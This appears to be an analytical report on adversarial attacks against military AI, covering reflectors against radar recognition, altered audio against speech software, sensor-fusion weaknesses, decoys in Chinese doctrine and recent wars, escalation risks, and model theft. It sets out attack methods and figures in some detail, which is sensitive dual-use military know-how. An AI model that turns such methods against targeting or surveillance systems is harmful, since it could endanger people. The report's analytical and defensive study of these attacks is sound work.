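The score was mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and here a correct report needed both an accurate box and the right vehicle type. To calculate average precision for one type, the reports are ranked from highest to lowest confidence, and precision is measured at each correct report, counting only that report and those ranked above it. The sum of these values is divided by the number of real vehicles of that type, so each missed vehicle counts as zero. For example,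 if a scene contains four T-72 tanks and the ranked reports are right, right, wrong and right, the precision values are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed tank adds 0. The average precision is 2.75 / 4, or 69 percent. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all vehicle types.

The detector's mAP was 57 percent on unaltered scenes. It fell to 32 percent with reflectors on the vehicles, but stayed at 57 percent with reflectors scattered at random. The team also searched for the best positions for three reflectors in a few scenes, and found that they did the most harm when clustered near a single vehicle.

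The 25-point drop can include mislabelled vehicles as well as missed ones, so it does not mean that a quarter of the vehicles went undetected. A T-72 with an accurate box but the label "T-62" counts as an error, just as a missed T-72 does, and RAND does not report the two separately. The difference matters because a mislabelled box, like the split boxes around RAND's Jeep, still shows an analyst where the vehicle is.

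RAND then retrained the detector on vehicles with a reflector at the centre, and its mAP returned to 56 percent. This recovery applies to reflectors of that size and in that position. An attacker could move the reflectors or use bigger ones. RAND expected that large enough reflectors would cover a scene completely, but did not test this.

Reflectors can also attract attention because they conceal a vehicle with glare. Simple image-processing software can find the bright spots without a trained model, and analysts know that such spots are usually man-made. A reflector in an empty field therefore gives the defender a reason to send a camera.

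Something similar happened at Kherson in 2022, when radar images appeared to show a pontoon bridge under construction across the Dnipro, next to a damaged rail bridge. Optical satellite pictures then showed only a line of pyramid-shaped reflectors in the water, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Building 'Ghost Bridges' With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine*. The British Defence Ministry described the reflectors on 4 August, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UK Intelligence* (2022). Reuters' *UK says Ukraine's targeting of Russian strongholds pressures Russia's resupply logistics* reports the ministry's view that Russia was probably trying to hide the real bridge from SAR and possibly from missile-targeting equipment. Covert Shores' *OSINT*, a post about similar reflector barges at the Kerch Bridge, doubts that they achieved anything, because Ukraine's HIMARS rockets do not use radar to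 find their targets. The reflectors did mislead people viewing the radar images for a few days, until somebody compared the images with a photograph.

### Newer attacks on radar recognition

RAND placed its reflectors at the centre of the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues used a search program to choose the position and angle of each reflector, on or near the vehicle, to cause as many errors as possible. They assume the attacker knows the recognition model and the radar's specifications but not the radar's viewing direction. Each reflector returns a strong echo over a quarter of a circle, so four can cover every direction. The table covers images the model recognised correctly without reflectors and gives the share it got wrong once simulated reflectors were added.

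| Reflectors | What the attacker knows of the viewing direction | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, random positions | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, computed positions | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, computed positions | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, computed positions | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, computed position | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, computed position | Exact direction | 99.2% |

In both arrangements, each reflector faces a different quarter of the circle, and the radar detects only one of them from any direction. The gap between 7.4 and 69.1 percent therefore shows that the reflectors do more than dazzle the radar. The computed positions exploit weaknesses in the model, some of which are common to several models. Reflectors arranged to fool one network also fooled another in 76.9 percent of cases, though the rate was lower for other pairs of models.

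However, this test covered only classification. Each image showed one vehicle near the centre, and the model had to choose among ten types, so the attack made it misidentify vehicles but did not hide them. The 99.2 percent figure is also generous, because the researchers measured it on the same images they had used to compute the positions.

The simulation leaves out shadows, as well as echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. A crew would have to mount each reflector precisely, perhaps where it blocked a turret or a sight, and rearrange the reflectors whenever the vehicle moved against its background. Lemeire and colleagues did not test RAND's remedy of retraining the model on images with reflectors. They also say that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR recognition system. A Chinese survey, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, similarly describes existing methods as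 only "pseudo-physical".

Lemeire and colleagues argue that attackers have little need for subtlety, because people find SAR images hard to read and so rely on software. RAND considered the same bright spots and concluded that attackers do need to be subtle. Which view is right depends on the defender's routine. An untrained person cannot tell a T-72 from a truck in a radar image but may notice an extra bright spot if the system shows the image and not just the word "truck". *SRAW-Attack* (2026) gives RAND's view some support, noting that effective changes to SAR images often have to be more visible than changes to photographs.

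A jammer might avoid bright spots by weakening a target's echo. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) subtracted a faint computed pattern from radar images of ships. The detector then missed 41 percent of the ships, up from 4 percent, and false alarms rose from 0.04 to about one per image. Unlike the reflector study, this one made targets disappear, but the researchers altered finished images, using the known position of each ship. A real jammer would have to send a signal that cancelled part of the echo. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an error of 1.5 cm in the signal's path length would make that signal strengthen the echo instead.

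RAND also argued more generally that a jammer able to track the radar accurately enough to add false detail to its images can deceive human analysts as well as software, so the attacker has no reason to settle for a pattern that fools only the software. This argument is mostly convincing, although a faint change might go unnoticed for longer than a crude one. The work since 2022 therefore strengthens the case that SAR recognition is fragile in simulation, but it does not overturn RAND's judgement that practical methods are lacking.

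### Intercepted speech

Software that processes intercepted speech mainly identifies the speaker and transcribes the words. RAND imagined an attacker who alters a voice message before sending it so that the defender's software fails at both tasks. The recipient must still be able to understand the message, and RAND ruled out encryption.

The most sophisticated method RAND tried was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds computed noise too faint for a listener to notice. RAND recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered the recording so that a transcription model transcribed it as "continue forward". The attack requires full knowledge of the model and about a minute of computing for each second of speech. When both requirements were met, RAND could make the attack succeed every time.

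The team then compared this attack with three crude ones on a system that identifies speakers, using Mandarin recordings of 100 people, but did not compare their effects on transcription.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times a second a recorder measures the sound. Reducing it by 10 percent made identification much worse, yet a listener could not hear the difference. Defenders can respond by training models on several sampling rates or converting every recording to the lowest rate before analysis.

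RAND concluded that even in the attacker's best case, computed attacks work less well than ordinary signal manipulation. Its experiment does not quite show this, because it tested a speaker-identification system with Carlini-Wagner noise, which was designed to fool a transcription model. An attack designed for speaker identification might have done much better. RAND cites one such black-box attack, FAKEBOB, which succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of trials through the air and in 34 to 68 percent when transferred to other models.

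Most trials of adversarial audio took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. When RAND sent its own clips over a small radio, there was too much static for automatic transcription to work on either the altered or the unaltered clips. An army that relies on such software may lose more intelligence to bad reception than to adversarial attacks.

Crude manipulation is also easier to detect. In a statistical plot of the recordings, the quiet, noisy and low-rate clips formed separate groups, while the Carlini-Wagner clips were much harder to pick out. A defender could use such a plot to flag tampering, but static and weak signals are common on real radio links, so many of the flagged clips would not have been tampered with.

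RAND found that attacks on speech systems were maturing and could bring new risks, but it saw no practical new weakness in adding machine learning to synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Radio conditions still give defenders some protection. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a paper on networks that recognise radar jamming, reports that existing attacks tend to weaken when clocks drift, the signal's phase shifts or the noise level changes.

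### From several detections to one judgement

Sensor fusion combines reports from different kinds of sensor. Suppose a camera's software reports a possible truck with a score of 0.3, and two minutes later the radar's software reports a vehicle 12 m away with a score of 0.9. A radio receiver has also located a transmitter somewhere within 500 m. The fusion software first converts these reports to the same map coordinates and time reference. It then determines whether they concern the same object, a step called association. If they do, it uses a rule to combine the scores into one judgement and compares the result with earlier sightings to track the object over time.

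Some systems combine the data earlier. They merge the intermediate numbers, called features, that each sensor's network computes, and another network uses them to make a single detection. This can pick up weak evidence that separate detectors would discard, but it makes it harder to tell which sensor's data led to the result.

The benefit of fusion depends heavily on the rule for combining the sensors' reports. In a hypothetical system, three sensors, including a camera and a radar, each miss a real target 10 percent of the time and report a false one 5 percent of the time, with independent errors. An attacker then makes the camera miss every time, and later does the same to the radar.

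| Rule for reporting a target | Missed, no attack | Missed, camera fooled | Missed, camera and radar fooled | False alarms, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 14.3% |
| At least two must agree | 2.8% | 19% | 100% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |

No rule for combining sensors is best for every purpose. If a detection by one sensor is enough to report a target, hiding is very difficult, but analysts have to check many false alarms and a decoy needs to fool only one sensor. Requiring sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes hiding easier.

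RAND expected fusion to defeat most attacks, since a patch on a vehicle would not affect SAR or intercepted radio. It did not build a fusion system to test this. Its main evidence on how fusion can go wrong is a road accident that involved no attacker. In March 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

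Zhang and colleagues concluded from the crash that several sensors can fail together and that a majority vote may be too simple. Two of the three sensor systems did fail to detect the pedestrian correctly, but by RAND's own account, the car used whichever sensor had most recently produced a detection rather than a vote. The crash better supports RAND's other recommendation, that software should keep a continuous record of each object even when its label changes. Uber made that change, and federal investigators reported that the new software would have prevented the collision.

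### How an attacker can defeat fusion

A majority vote is weakest when a sensor detects nothing. Cloud can blind a camera, an enemy can jam a radar, and a radio receiver can't detect a target that isn't transmitting. If the software counts a missing detection as a vote against a target, an enemy who switches off the radio and fools the camera wins the vote, even if the radar clearly shows the vehicle. RAND's scenario assumes that at least one sensor detects the asset, but a single detection would not be enough under this rule. The software needs to distinguish a working sensor that finds nothing from a blinded one, and leave the blinded one out of the count.

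One sensor can also dominate the others. Suppose a system weights the camera's score by 0.7 and the radar's by 0.3, and reports anything with a combined score above 0.5. A vehicle that scores 0.9 on both sensors has a combined score of 0.9. If an attacker pushes the camera's score down to 0.1 while the radar's stays at 0.9, the combined score falls to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the system no longer reports the vehicle.

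The same thing can happen when systems merge features. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests in which researchers disturbed only the camera image in several driving systems. A large change in the camera's features could dominate the merged data, and even the mildest disturbance, a simulated motion blur, reduced detection performance by about 20 percent. Having a working radar did not guarantee that a system would use it when the camera failed.

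RAND's statement that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor is out of date for visible and thermal cameras. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that an ordinary printed pattern does not carry over to a thermal camera, because the camera records heat instead of reflected light. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses a patch whose colours also produce a pattern in the infrared image, so a single sheet can mislead both cameras. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks the step that matches evidence from the two cameras. It shifts the infrared evidence away from the visible object, so the two no longer line up as the fusion network requires.

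Lidar is harder to attack than a camera. According to *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), an attacker usually needs laser equipment or industrial 3D printers to alter lidar data, while a patch that fools a camera is cheap. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found earlier physical attacks hard to reproduce, but they transferred simulated attacks to a real lidar. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that coordinates false signals to a camera and a lidar, removing the disagreement between the sensors that would normally reveal the deception.

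These papers mostly concern cars and surveillance cameras, and the sensors they study are easier to fool together than RAND's three. Visible and thermal cameras both respond to an object's surface, so one sheet of material can affect both. SAR responds to shape and metal, and a radio receiver responds to transmissions, so RAND's confidence in its combination is still justified against any single patch. But an enemy could counter each sensor separately, with netting against the camera, reflectors against the radar and radio silence against the receiver. Decoys that imitate several signatures at once can also make the sensors all report the same false target.

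A defender can lose information even when sensor fusion works as designed. At Kherson, the radar showed a bridge while the camera showed open water with reflectors in it, and this contradiction exposed the deception. Software that averaged the two readings into one score would have displayed an uncertain bridge detection, with no sign of attempted deception.

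## Decoys against AI-assisted targeting: Chinese exercises and doctrine

RAND's trial did not include decoys, which require no computed pattern and no knowledge of the model. A decoy is meant to cause a false positive, and a detector that has learned well what a gun looks like may be more likely than a poor one to mistake a fake gun for a real one. A recent account of an exercise by the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes how this could work in battle.

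### The ambush at Zhurihe

Zhurihe, in Inner Mongolia, is China's largest training base. US Army T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026) describes it as a direct counterpart to the US Army's National Training Center, where visiting units fight a permanent force that plays the enemy. In Chinese exercises, the Chinese side is Red and the enemy is Blue.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, published in November 2025, describes an exercise in which Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting led it to fire at false targets. Blue attacked Red's artillery at night, firing in waves, and plumes rose from the "destroyed" batteries. Blue then began to move its guns, expecting return fire, but exercise control called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander explained afterwards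 that he had spread decoy guns over the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops.

The ruse works because firing a gun reveals its position. Radar can track a shell in flight and trace its path back to the gun, and the flash and noise also help locate it. Red lost some dummies but learned where Blue's guns were. Although Blue fired first, Red was the attacker in the sense used here because it manipulated Blue's targeting system.

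Defense One does not give the date of the exercise or identify the Chinese report behind the story. The account almost certainly comes from the PLA, because it relies on the exercise controllers' ruling and the winning commander's explanation. An army has reasons to publicise such a victory, such as teaching its officers or worrying its rivals.

Even taken at face value, the story does not give the number of decoys or real guns, or describe Blue's software. It also reports no comparison run in which Blue used the same software and Red had no decoys, or in which Red used the decoys and Blue's officers chose targets by hand. Blue's losses do not measure the weakness of its AI, because firing at real batteries would also have exposed Blue's guns.

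Decoys can work even against an opponent that doesn't use AI. A brigade of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division set out inflatable guns and radio emitters that sent false signals, and its opponents attacked them and revealed their own positions, according to TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*. AI-assisted targeting may make such attacks on decoys faster. If software finds a battery, matches it to a weapon and recommends a strike within a minute or two, the side using it can fire on a whole field of decoys before anyone questions why so many guns are in the open.

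### Data, algorithms and computing power

Published Chinese proposals for countering an enemy's AI go beyond decoys. In May 2025, an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that the most reliable way to break it was to attack all three at once. Defense One summarises this article and related Chinese writing.

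Attacks on data include planting junk or corrupted examples, which is a form of poisoning, and changing what sensors pick up. An army might fit an ordinary truck with coatings and emitters that imitate a missile launcher's radar echo, heat and engine vibration. The defender's sensors and network would work correctly, but the readings would show a launcher that is not there. Such a decoy could mislead even a system that combines several sensors.

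Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to exploit weak points in the model. Chinese writers also propose disrupting an AI's "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. Rewards are used in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to prefer the ones that earn points. If a search drone had earned points in training for flying towards anything that resembled a convoy, an enemy who knew this could use decoys to keep it busy. However, most such programs receive rewards only during training, so an enemy in the field would usually have to exploit what the program has already learned, which requires some knowledge of how it behaves.

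Attacks on computing power come in two forms. A "hard kill" destroys data centres or communication links with missiles or a cyberattack. A "soft kill" floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise and false signals so that the defender wastes its limited computing power on them. Whether a soft kill would work depends on the software. Many image detectors do about the same amount of calculation on a picture of empty desert as on one full of decoys, so adding objects barely slows them. The step that matches new detections to earlier ones is easier to overload. A program that compares every detection with every existing track makes 10,000 comparisons for 100 of each and a million for 1,000 of each. Good software avoids most of these by comparing only objects that are close together. The people who review the alerts have no similar shortcut, so they are likely to be overloaded before the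 computers are.

*PLA Daily* favours attacking all three parts together, which makes some sense because a defender repairs damage to one part with the other two. If analysts discover that a new kind of decoy is fooling their detector, they can retrain it, as RAND did with its corner reflectors, but only with trustworthy pictures and working computers. An attacker who has also corrupted the image archive and cut the link to the data centre can keep the decoys working for longer. This is difficult in practice because a force has to coordinate camouflage crews, jammers, hackers and missile units, and the data centre may be in the defender's home territory, where a strike would widen the war.

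The three categories also overlap. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, cited by Defense One, lists data pollution and backdoors among soft-kill techniques, whereas the *PLA Daily* scheme would put them under data. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, prepared with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, uses the same three categories. It concludes that people are more vulnerable than any of them, because they fall for phishing, are prone to cognitive bias, and may lose skills as machines take over their tasks.

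### Doctrine, training and capability

It is easy to run Chinese statements together into a picture of a finished capability. They are evidence of different things.

Articles in *PLA Daily* and studies by military researchers show what Chinese officers are thinking and what some of them want the force to do. Defense One concludes that the PLA treats the parts of enemy AI as separate targets and assigns work against each. That may be right, but a newspaper series doesn't establish that the PLA has ordered this work, and armed forces publish many ideas they never fund.

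There is less evidence of training, and some of it concerns protecting Chinese operators and machines from deception. In August 2023 a PLA air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so that its pilots had to tell decoys from real equipment. People who practise spotting decoys presumably also learn something about making them. A 2024 study proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders could come to depend on technology and amplify biases in its training data. Of the training events that Defense One describes, Zhurihe is the only one in which a Chinese unit deceived an opponent's AI-assisted targeting.

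Evidence about the equipment comes mostly from sales catalogues. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Huaqin Technology sells camouflage meant to hide equipment from radar, infrared and visible light at once, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false radar targets. These products probably exist and some may work well, but sellers' descriptions do not establish how often a particular recognition model mistakes a decoy for real equipment, and Defense One cites no such measurement.

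The PLA is also building the kind of system that decoys can deceive. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to correlate intelligence from several sources automatically by target location. Most of the requests relevant to command, intelligence and targeting had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The PLA hopes that decision-support systems will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. If those weaknesses are real, the officers who most need the software's advice may also be the least able to notice when an enemy has manipulated it.

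Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States invest in deception and in countering Chinese sensors. Taiwan has a more immediate interest in both. Writing in a Taiwanese naval journal, 張 warns in *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* that Chinese decision software may be able to fill gaps in sensor data and so find forces that Taiwan has tried to conceal. He proposes that the navy respond with data pollution and tactical deception.

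### How decoys change the meaning of an alert

Decoys can make a detector much less useful even if it performs as well as it did in testing. Suppose it searches an area with 1,000 objects, 20 of which are missile launchers. It finds 18 of the launchers, or 90 percent, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 980 objects, or 19.6 on average. Of its 37.6 alerts, 18 are real, so an alert has a 48 percent chance of being a launcher.

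That figure is low because ordinary objects outnumber launchers by 49 to 1, and mistaking even 2 percent of them for launchers produces a fair number of false alarms. It already surprises many people, who expect a detector with a 2 percent error rate to be right nearly every time.

The attacker now adds 60 decoys, three for each launcher, and the detector flags 80 percent of them. This adds 48 alerts and brings the total to 85.6. The detector still finds the same 18 launchers, but only 21 percent of its alerts are real. In general,

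share of alerts that are real = rL / (rL + fN + dD)

where L, N and D are the numbers of launchers, ordinary objects and decoys, and r, f and d are the fractions of each that the detector flags. The attacker controls D directly and can influence d with better workmanship.

Three decoys per launcher is a modest assumption. Britain has sent Ukraine as many as 30 decoys for each real vehicle, according to *The Times*, as cited by Euromaidan Press (2025). The last column below applies that ratio to the same hypothetical detector. The bottom row assumes that the defender has 20 missiles, fires each at a different alert chosen at random, and always hits.

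| | No decoys | 60 decoys | 600 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ordinary objects flagged | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Decoys flagged | 0 | 48 | 480 |
| Total alerts | 37.6 | 85.6 | 517.6 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 48% | 21% | 3.5% |
| Launchers hit by 20 missiles | 9.6 | 4.2 | 0.7 |

Review also takes longer. If an analyst needs two minutes for each alert, the original list takes an hour and a quarter. With 60 decoys it takes nearly three hours, and a mobile launcher near the end of the list may have moved by then. With 600 it takes more than 17 hours. A commander under pressure can add analysts, shorten each check or skip some alerts, but the last two options help the attacker.

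Raising the display threshold helps only a little against decoys. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the launchers found to 70 percent and the ordinary objects flagged to 0.5 percent. Without decoys, this would be worthwhile, because 14 of the 18.9 alerts, or 74 percent, would be launchers. But decoys look much more like launchers than a bus or a barn does, so many of them score high. If the detector still flags 60 percent of them, there are 54.9 alerts and only 26 percent are real. The stricter threshold therefore misses four more launchers and raises the share of alerts that are real by only five points.

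By the same calculation, cheap decoys can be a better buy than excellent ones. If a perfect copy costs ten times as much as a reasonable imitation, the attacker can have six perfect copies or 60 imitations. The detector flags about 5 of the perfect copies or 48 of the imitations. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* makes a related argument to the US Army that medium-quality, "good enough" decoys suit a battlefield with cheap attack drones and automatic target recognition. An imitation that passes one detector may still fail when the defender checks it with a different sensor.

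This example treats the decoys as independent objects, but a careless crew might park them in a neat row that gives them all away. It also assumes that the defender cannot learn from the first strikes. After hitting a few dummies, analysts might notice that the wreckage has no engine, or that a "launcher" has left no wheel tracks, and then discard dozens of similar alerts at once. Retraining the detector on pictures of known decoys could bring the same benefit if the images show a visible difference between decoys and real launchers.

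An acceptance test would probably miss the problem, because the two rates usually quoted, 90 percent of launchers found and 2 percent of other objects wrongly flagged, remain true. To learn how the detector would perform against this enemy, testers would have to put decoys in the test area.

### Striped trucks and false aircraft in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have used decoys throughout their war, but most public evidence concerns deceiving people. British decoys, for example, are printed images of real equipment such as Challenger 2 tanks, which workers in Ukraine can assemble within hours. Colonel Olly Todd, a procurement officer with the British team, thought people could be "quite easily fooled" by them, but he did not report how recognition software responds.

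A Russian BM-35 attack drone hit a full-size model of an F-16 at Kanatove airfield on 26 January 2026, according to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield*. Open-source analysts and the Russian unit confirmed that the aircraft was a dummy. The strike is good evidence that the decoy attracted an attack, but not that software chose the target.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes Russian and Ukrainian work on drones that store an image of a target and keep tracking it as it moves. If a pilot mistakes a dummy for an F-16 and selects it, the software may then track the dummy perfectly. A record of the strike would show an AI-assisted drone destroying a decoy, even though the pilot made the recognition error.

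The clearest attempt to mislead recognition software is the camouflage on Russian supply trucks photographed in 2026, which were painted with black and white stripes and swirling patterns. Experts interviewed by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty thought the paint was meant for the computer vision in drone targeting rather than for human eyes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that a model may not recognise a zebra-striped truck because its training data probably contains few of them.

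This would be an evasion attack that relies on the trucks looking unfamiliar to the model. Defence Leaders calls it an open question whether the stripes defeat machine-learning targeting, which seems right given that the evidence is photographs and expert opinion. Any advantage may also be brief, because Ukrainian developers can add pictures of striped trucks to their training data, including some from the same social media posts. Since hardly any civilian trucks have such stripes, a retrained model might then find the painted trucks more easily than plain ones.

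### Dummy launchers in the Iran war

The 2026 war against Iran compares more directly with the launcher example, because US forces used Maven to help find and strike targets on a large scale. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours.

By early April, American intelligence was unsure how much those strikes had achieved. The New York Times reported on 3 April that Iran was using many decoys, including dummy launchers, according to The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*. Analysts could not determine how many of the launchers that US and Israeli forces had hit were real. Another summary of the newspaper's reporting, i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, contrasts this uncertainty with the Pentagon's claim that more than 11,000 targets were struck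 in five weeks. Decoys were only one reason for the doubt, because Iran was also repairing damaged underground sites, sometimes within hours.

Shorouk News' *نيويورك تايمز* adds that Washington had no accurate estimate of Iran's launchers before the war. That makes the problem worse than in the worked example, where the defender knew there were 20 real launchers. If that defender struck all 85.6 alerts and, viewing the wreckage from above, could recognise the ordinary objects but not the dummies, it would count 66 destroyed launchers when it had destroyed only 18. A sound earlier estimate of 20 would show that the count was impossible, but without one the defender might mistake it for a major success.

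None of these accounts shows that Iranian dummies fooled recognition software. The dummies might have deceived human analysts, or American commanders might have decided to hit every plausible launcher because they considered missing a real one worse than wasting a bomb. The US military would have to release records of what its software flagged, what score it assigned, and who approved the strike to settle the matter.

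Iran reportedly painted life-size aircraft and helicopters on the ground for a few dollars each, and an analyst, Patricia Marins, suggested that an Mi-17 helicopter in an Israeli strike video might be one of these paintings. Soha's *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?* relays the story from the news agency ILKHA and notes that neither the United States nor Israel has independently confirmed that a strike hit a painting. A painting could plausibly pass for a real aircraft in an overhead photograph, but it has no height and almost no effect on radar.

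Iran's opponents also used deception. In *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) describe wreckage as the clearest evidence so far that US forces have used the ADM-160 over Iran. The ADM-160 is a small air-launched decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar. The article does not establish how Iranian radar crews responded.

An anonymous Israeli defence official told NPR (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026) that before the war, US warplanes stood in plain view in southern Israel to draw attention while Israeli jets prepared elsewhere. Iran may have been watching through Chinese satellite images. Because the aircraft were real, an analyst could have misjudged where the attack would come from even if a detector had labelled every one correctly.

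### Attribution and escalation

The laws of war have long accepted decoys as a legitimate ruse, and inspecting one usually makes both the deception and the side responsible fairly clear. Attribution is much harder when a targeting system begins to produce bad recommendations and there is no physical object to examine.

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry published on 29 September, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating. The findings, set out in RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, come from five scenarios, which describe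 ways a crisis could go wrong but do not estimate how likely each is.

A government may be unable to tell an attack on its AI from an ordinary malfunction. Suppose a coastal surveillance system stops reporting ships during a standoff. If the cause is a faulty software update but commanders suspect sabotage, they may retaliate for an attack that never happened. If an enemy has blinded the system but commanders assume a fault, they may lose hours they needed. RAND adds that there are more possible suspects because non-state groups also have access to these techniques.

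Investigations can be slow even when the broad facts are known. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians. Media reports cited by O'Connor blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but nearly nine months later the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. The delay may be political as much as technical. Either way, a rival government that had to decide within hours whether an error was deliberate would have little evidence.

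RAND also warns of entanglement between conventional and nuclear command networks. An attacker might corrupt a data link to confuse an artillery targeting system without knowing that the same link carries nuclear warnings. The defender could reasonably read this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that military decision software increasingly mixes intelligence with commercial and public information, so corruption meant for one targeting system could spread to civilian users and cause unintended harm.

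The Atlantic Council argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once forces depend on it. It expects escalation to still depend on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, whether or not AI was involved. Most participants in its workshop preferred to respond to a hypothetical AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic with diplomacy and electronic warfare. They thought it politically unacceptable for NATO to use a nuclear electromagnetic pulse to repel such an attack over its own territory. The exercise concerned an attack that used AI, so it is weaker evidence of how governments would respond to an attack on their own AI.

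The "not new in kind" argument works well for stolen model files, sabotaged data centres and dummy guns because they all have close precedents. It works less well for attacks on the physical scene, such as a computed pattern on a roof, because investigators have no network intrusion to trace. But the disagreement makes little practical difference. The Atlantic Council itself warns that speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation, and that foreign interference may be hard to distinguish from system failure, which is close to RAND's position.

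RAND finds that adversarial attacks may tip the balance towards the offence. A state that believes it can blind an opponent's AI at the start of a war has a reason to move first, and the opponent has a reason to act before that happens. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, identifies a related pressure: decision-support systems can shorten the time for deliberation, and an opaque recommendation can bias a leader towards acting. Decoys could add to that pressure, because forty-eight extra alerts might look like a missile force preparing to fire when the other side had only put out dummies to protect itself.

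Yet decoys can also make a first strike less tempting. SIPRI worries that autonomous systems able to find and destroy nuclear forces could threaten a country's ability to retaliate. In the launcher example, a state planning a disarming strike with 40 missiles could fire at every alert and expect to destroy 18 of the 20 launchers. With 60 decoys deployed, the same 40 missiles would destroy about eight launchers, leaving about 12 able to fire back.

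## What an enemy gains by stealing a model or its training data

An attacker who computes a pattern needs a model to calculate it on, either the defender's own or a substitute, while someone making a decoy does not. This gives an enemy a reason to steal the model or its training data. Before the outdoor trial with the Jeep, Zhang and colleagues used a computer experiment to measure how much such a theft would help.

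### Five attackers with different knowledge

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour pictures. Each is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one object from ten equally common classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. RAND trained a simple classifier that labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. RAND then used the single-step fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 pictures that were new to the classifier.

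RAND simulated five attackers. One had an exact copy of the model. The other four had to train a substitute, compute the attack on it and rely on the attack transferring to the real model. These four differed in whether they had the defender's training data and whether they knew the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. Attackers without the data trained the substitute on other pictures, and those without the architecture wrongly guessed a smaller network.

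| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

An attacker with an exact copy of the model did only ten points better than one with no inside knowledge, because the attacks transferred so well between models. An attacker with the training data and architecture still ended up with different parameters, because training starts from random numbers that RAND kept secret, but did almost as much damage as the attacker with the exact copy.

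The gap also looks small because accuracy had little further to fall. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, and the least informed attacker had already cut the classifier's accuracy to 18 percent. The thief cut it to less than half that level. RAND judged that either result would be enough to disrupt the defender's operations.

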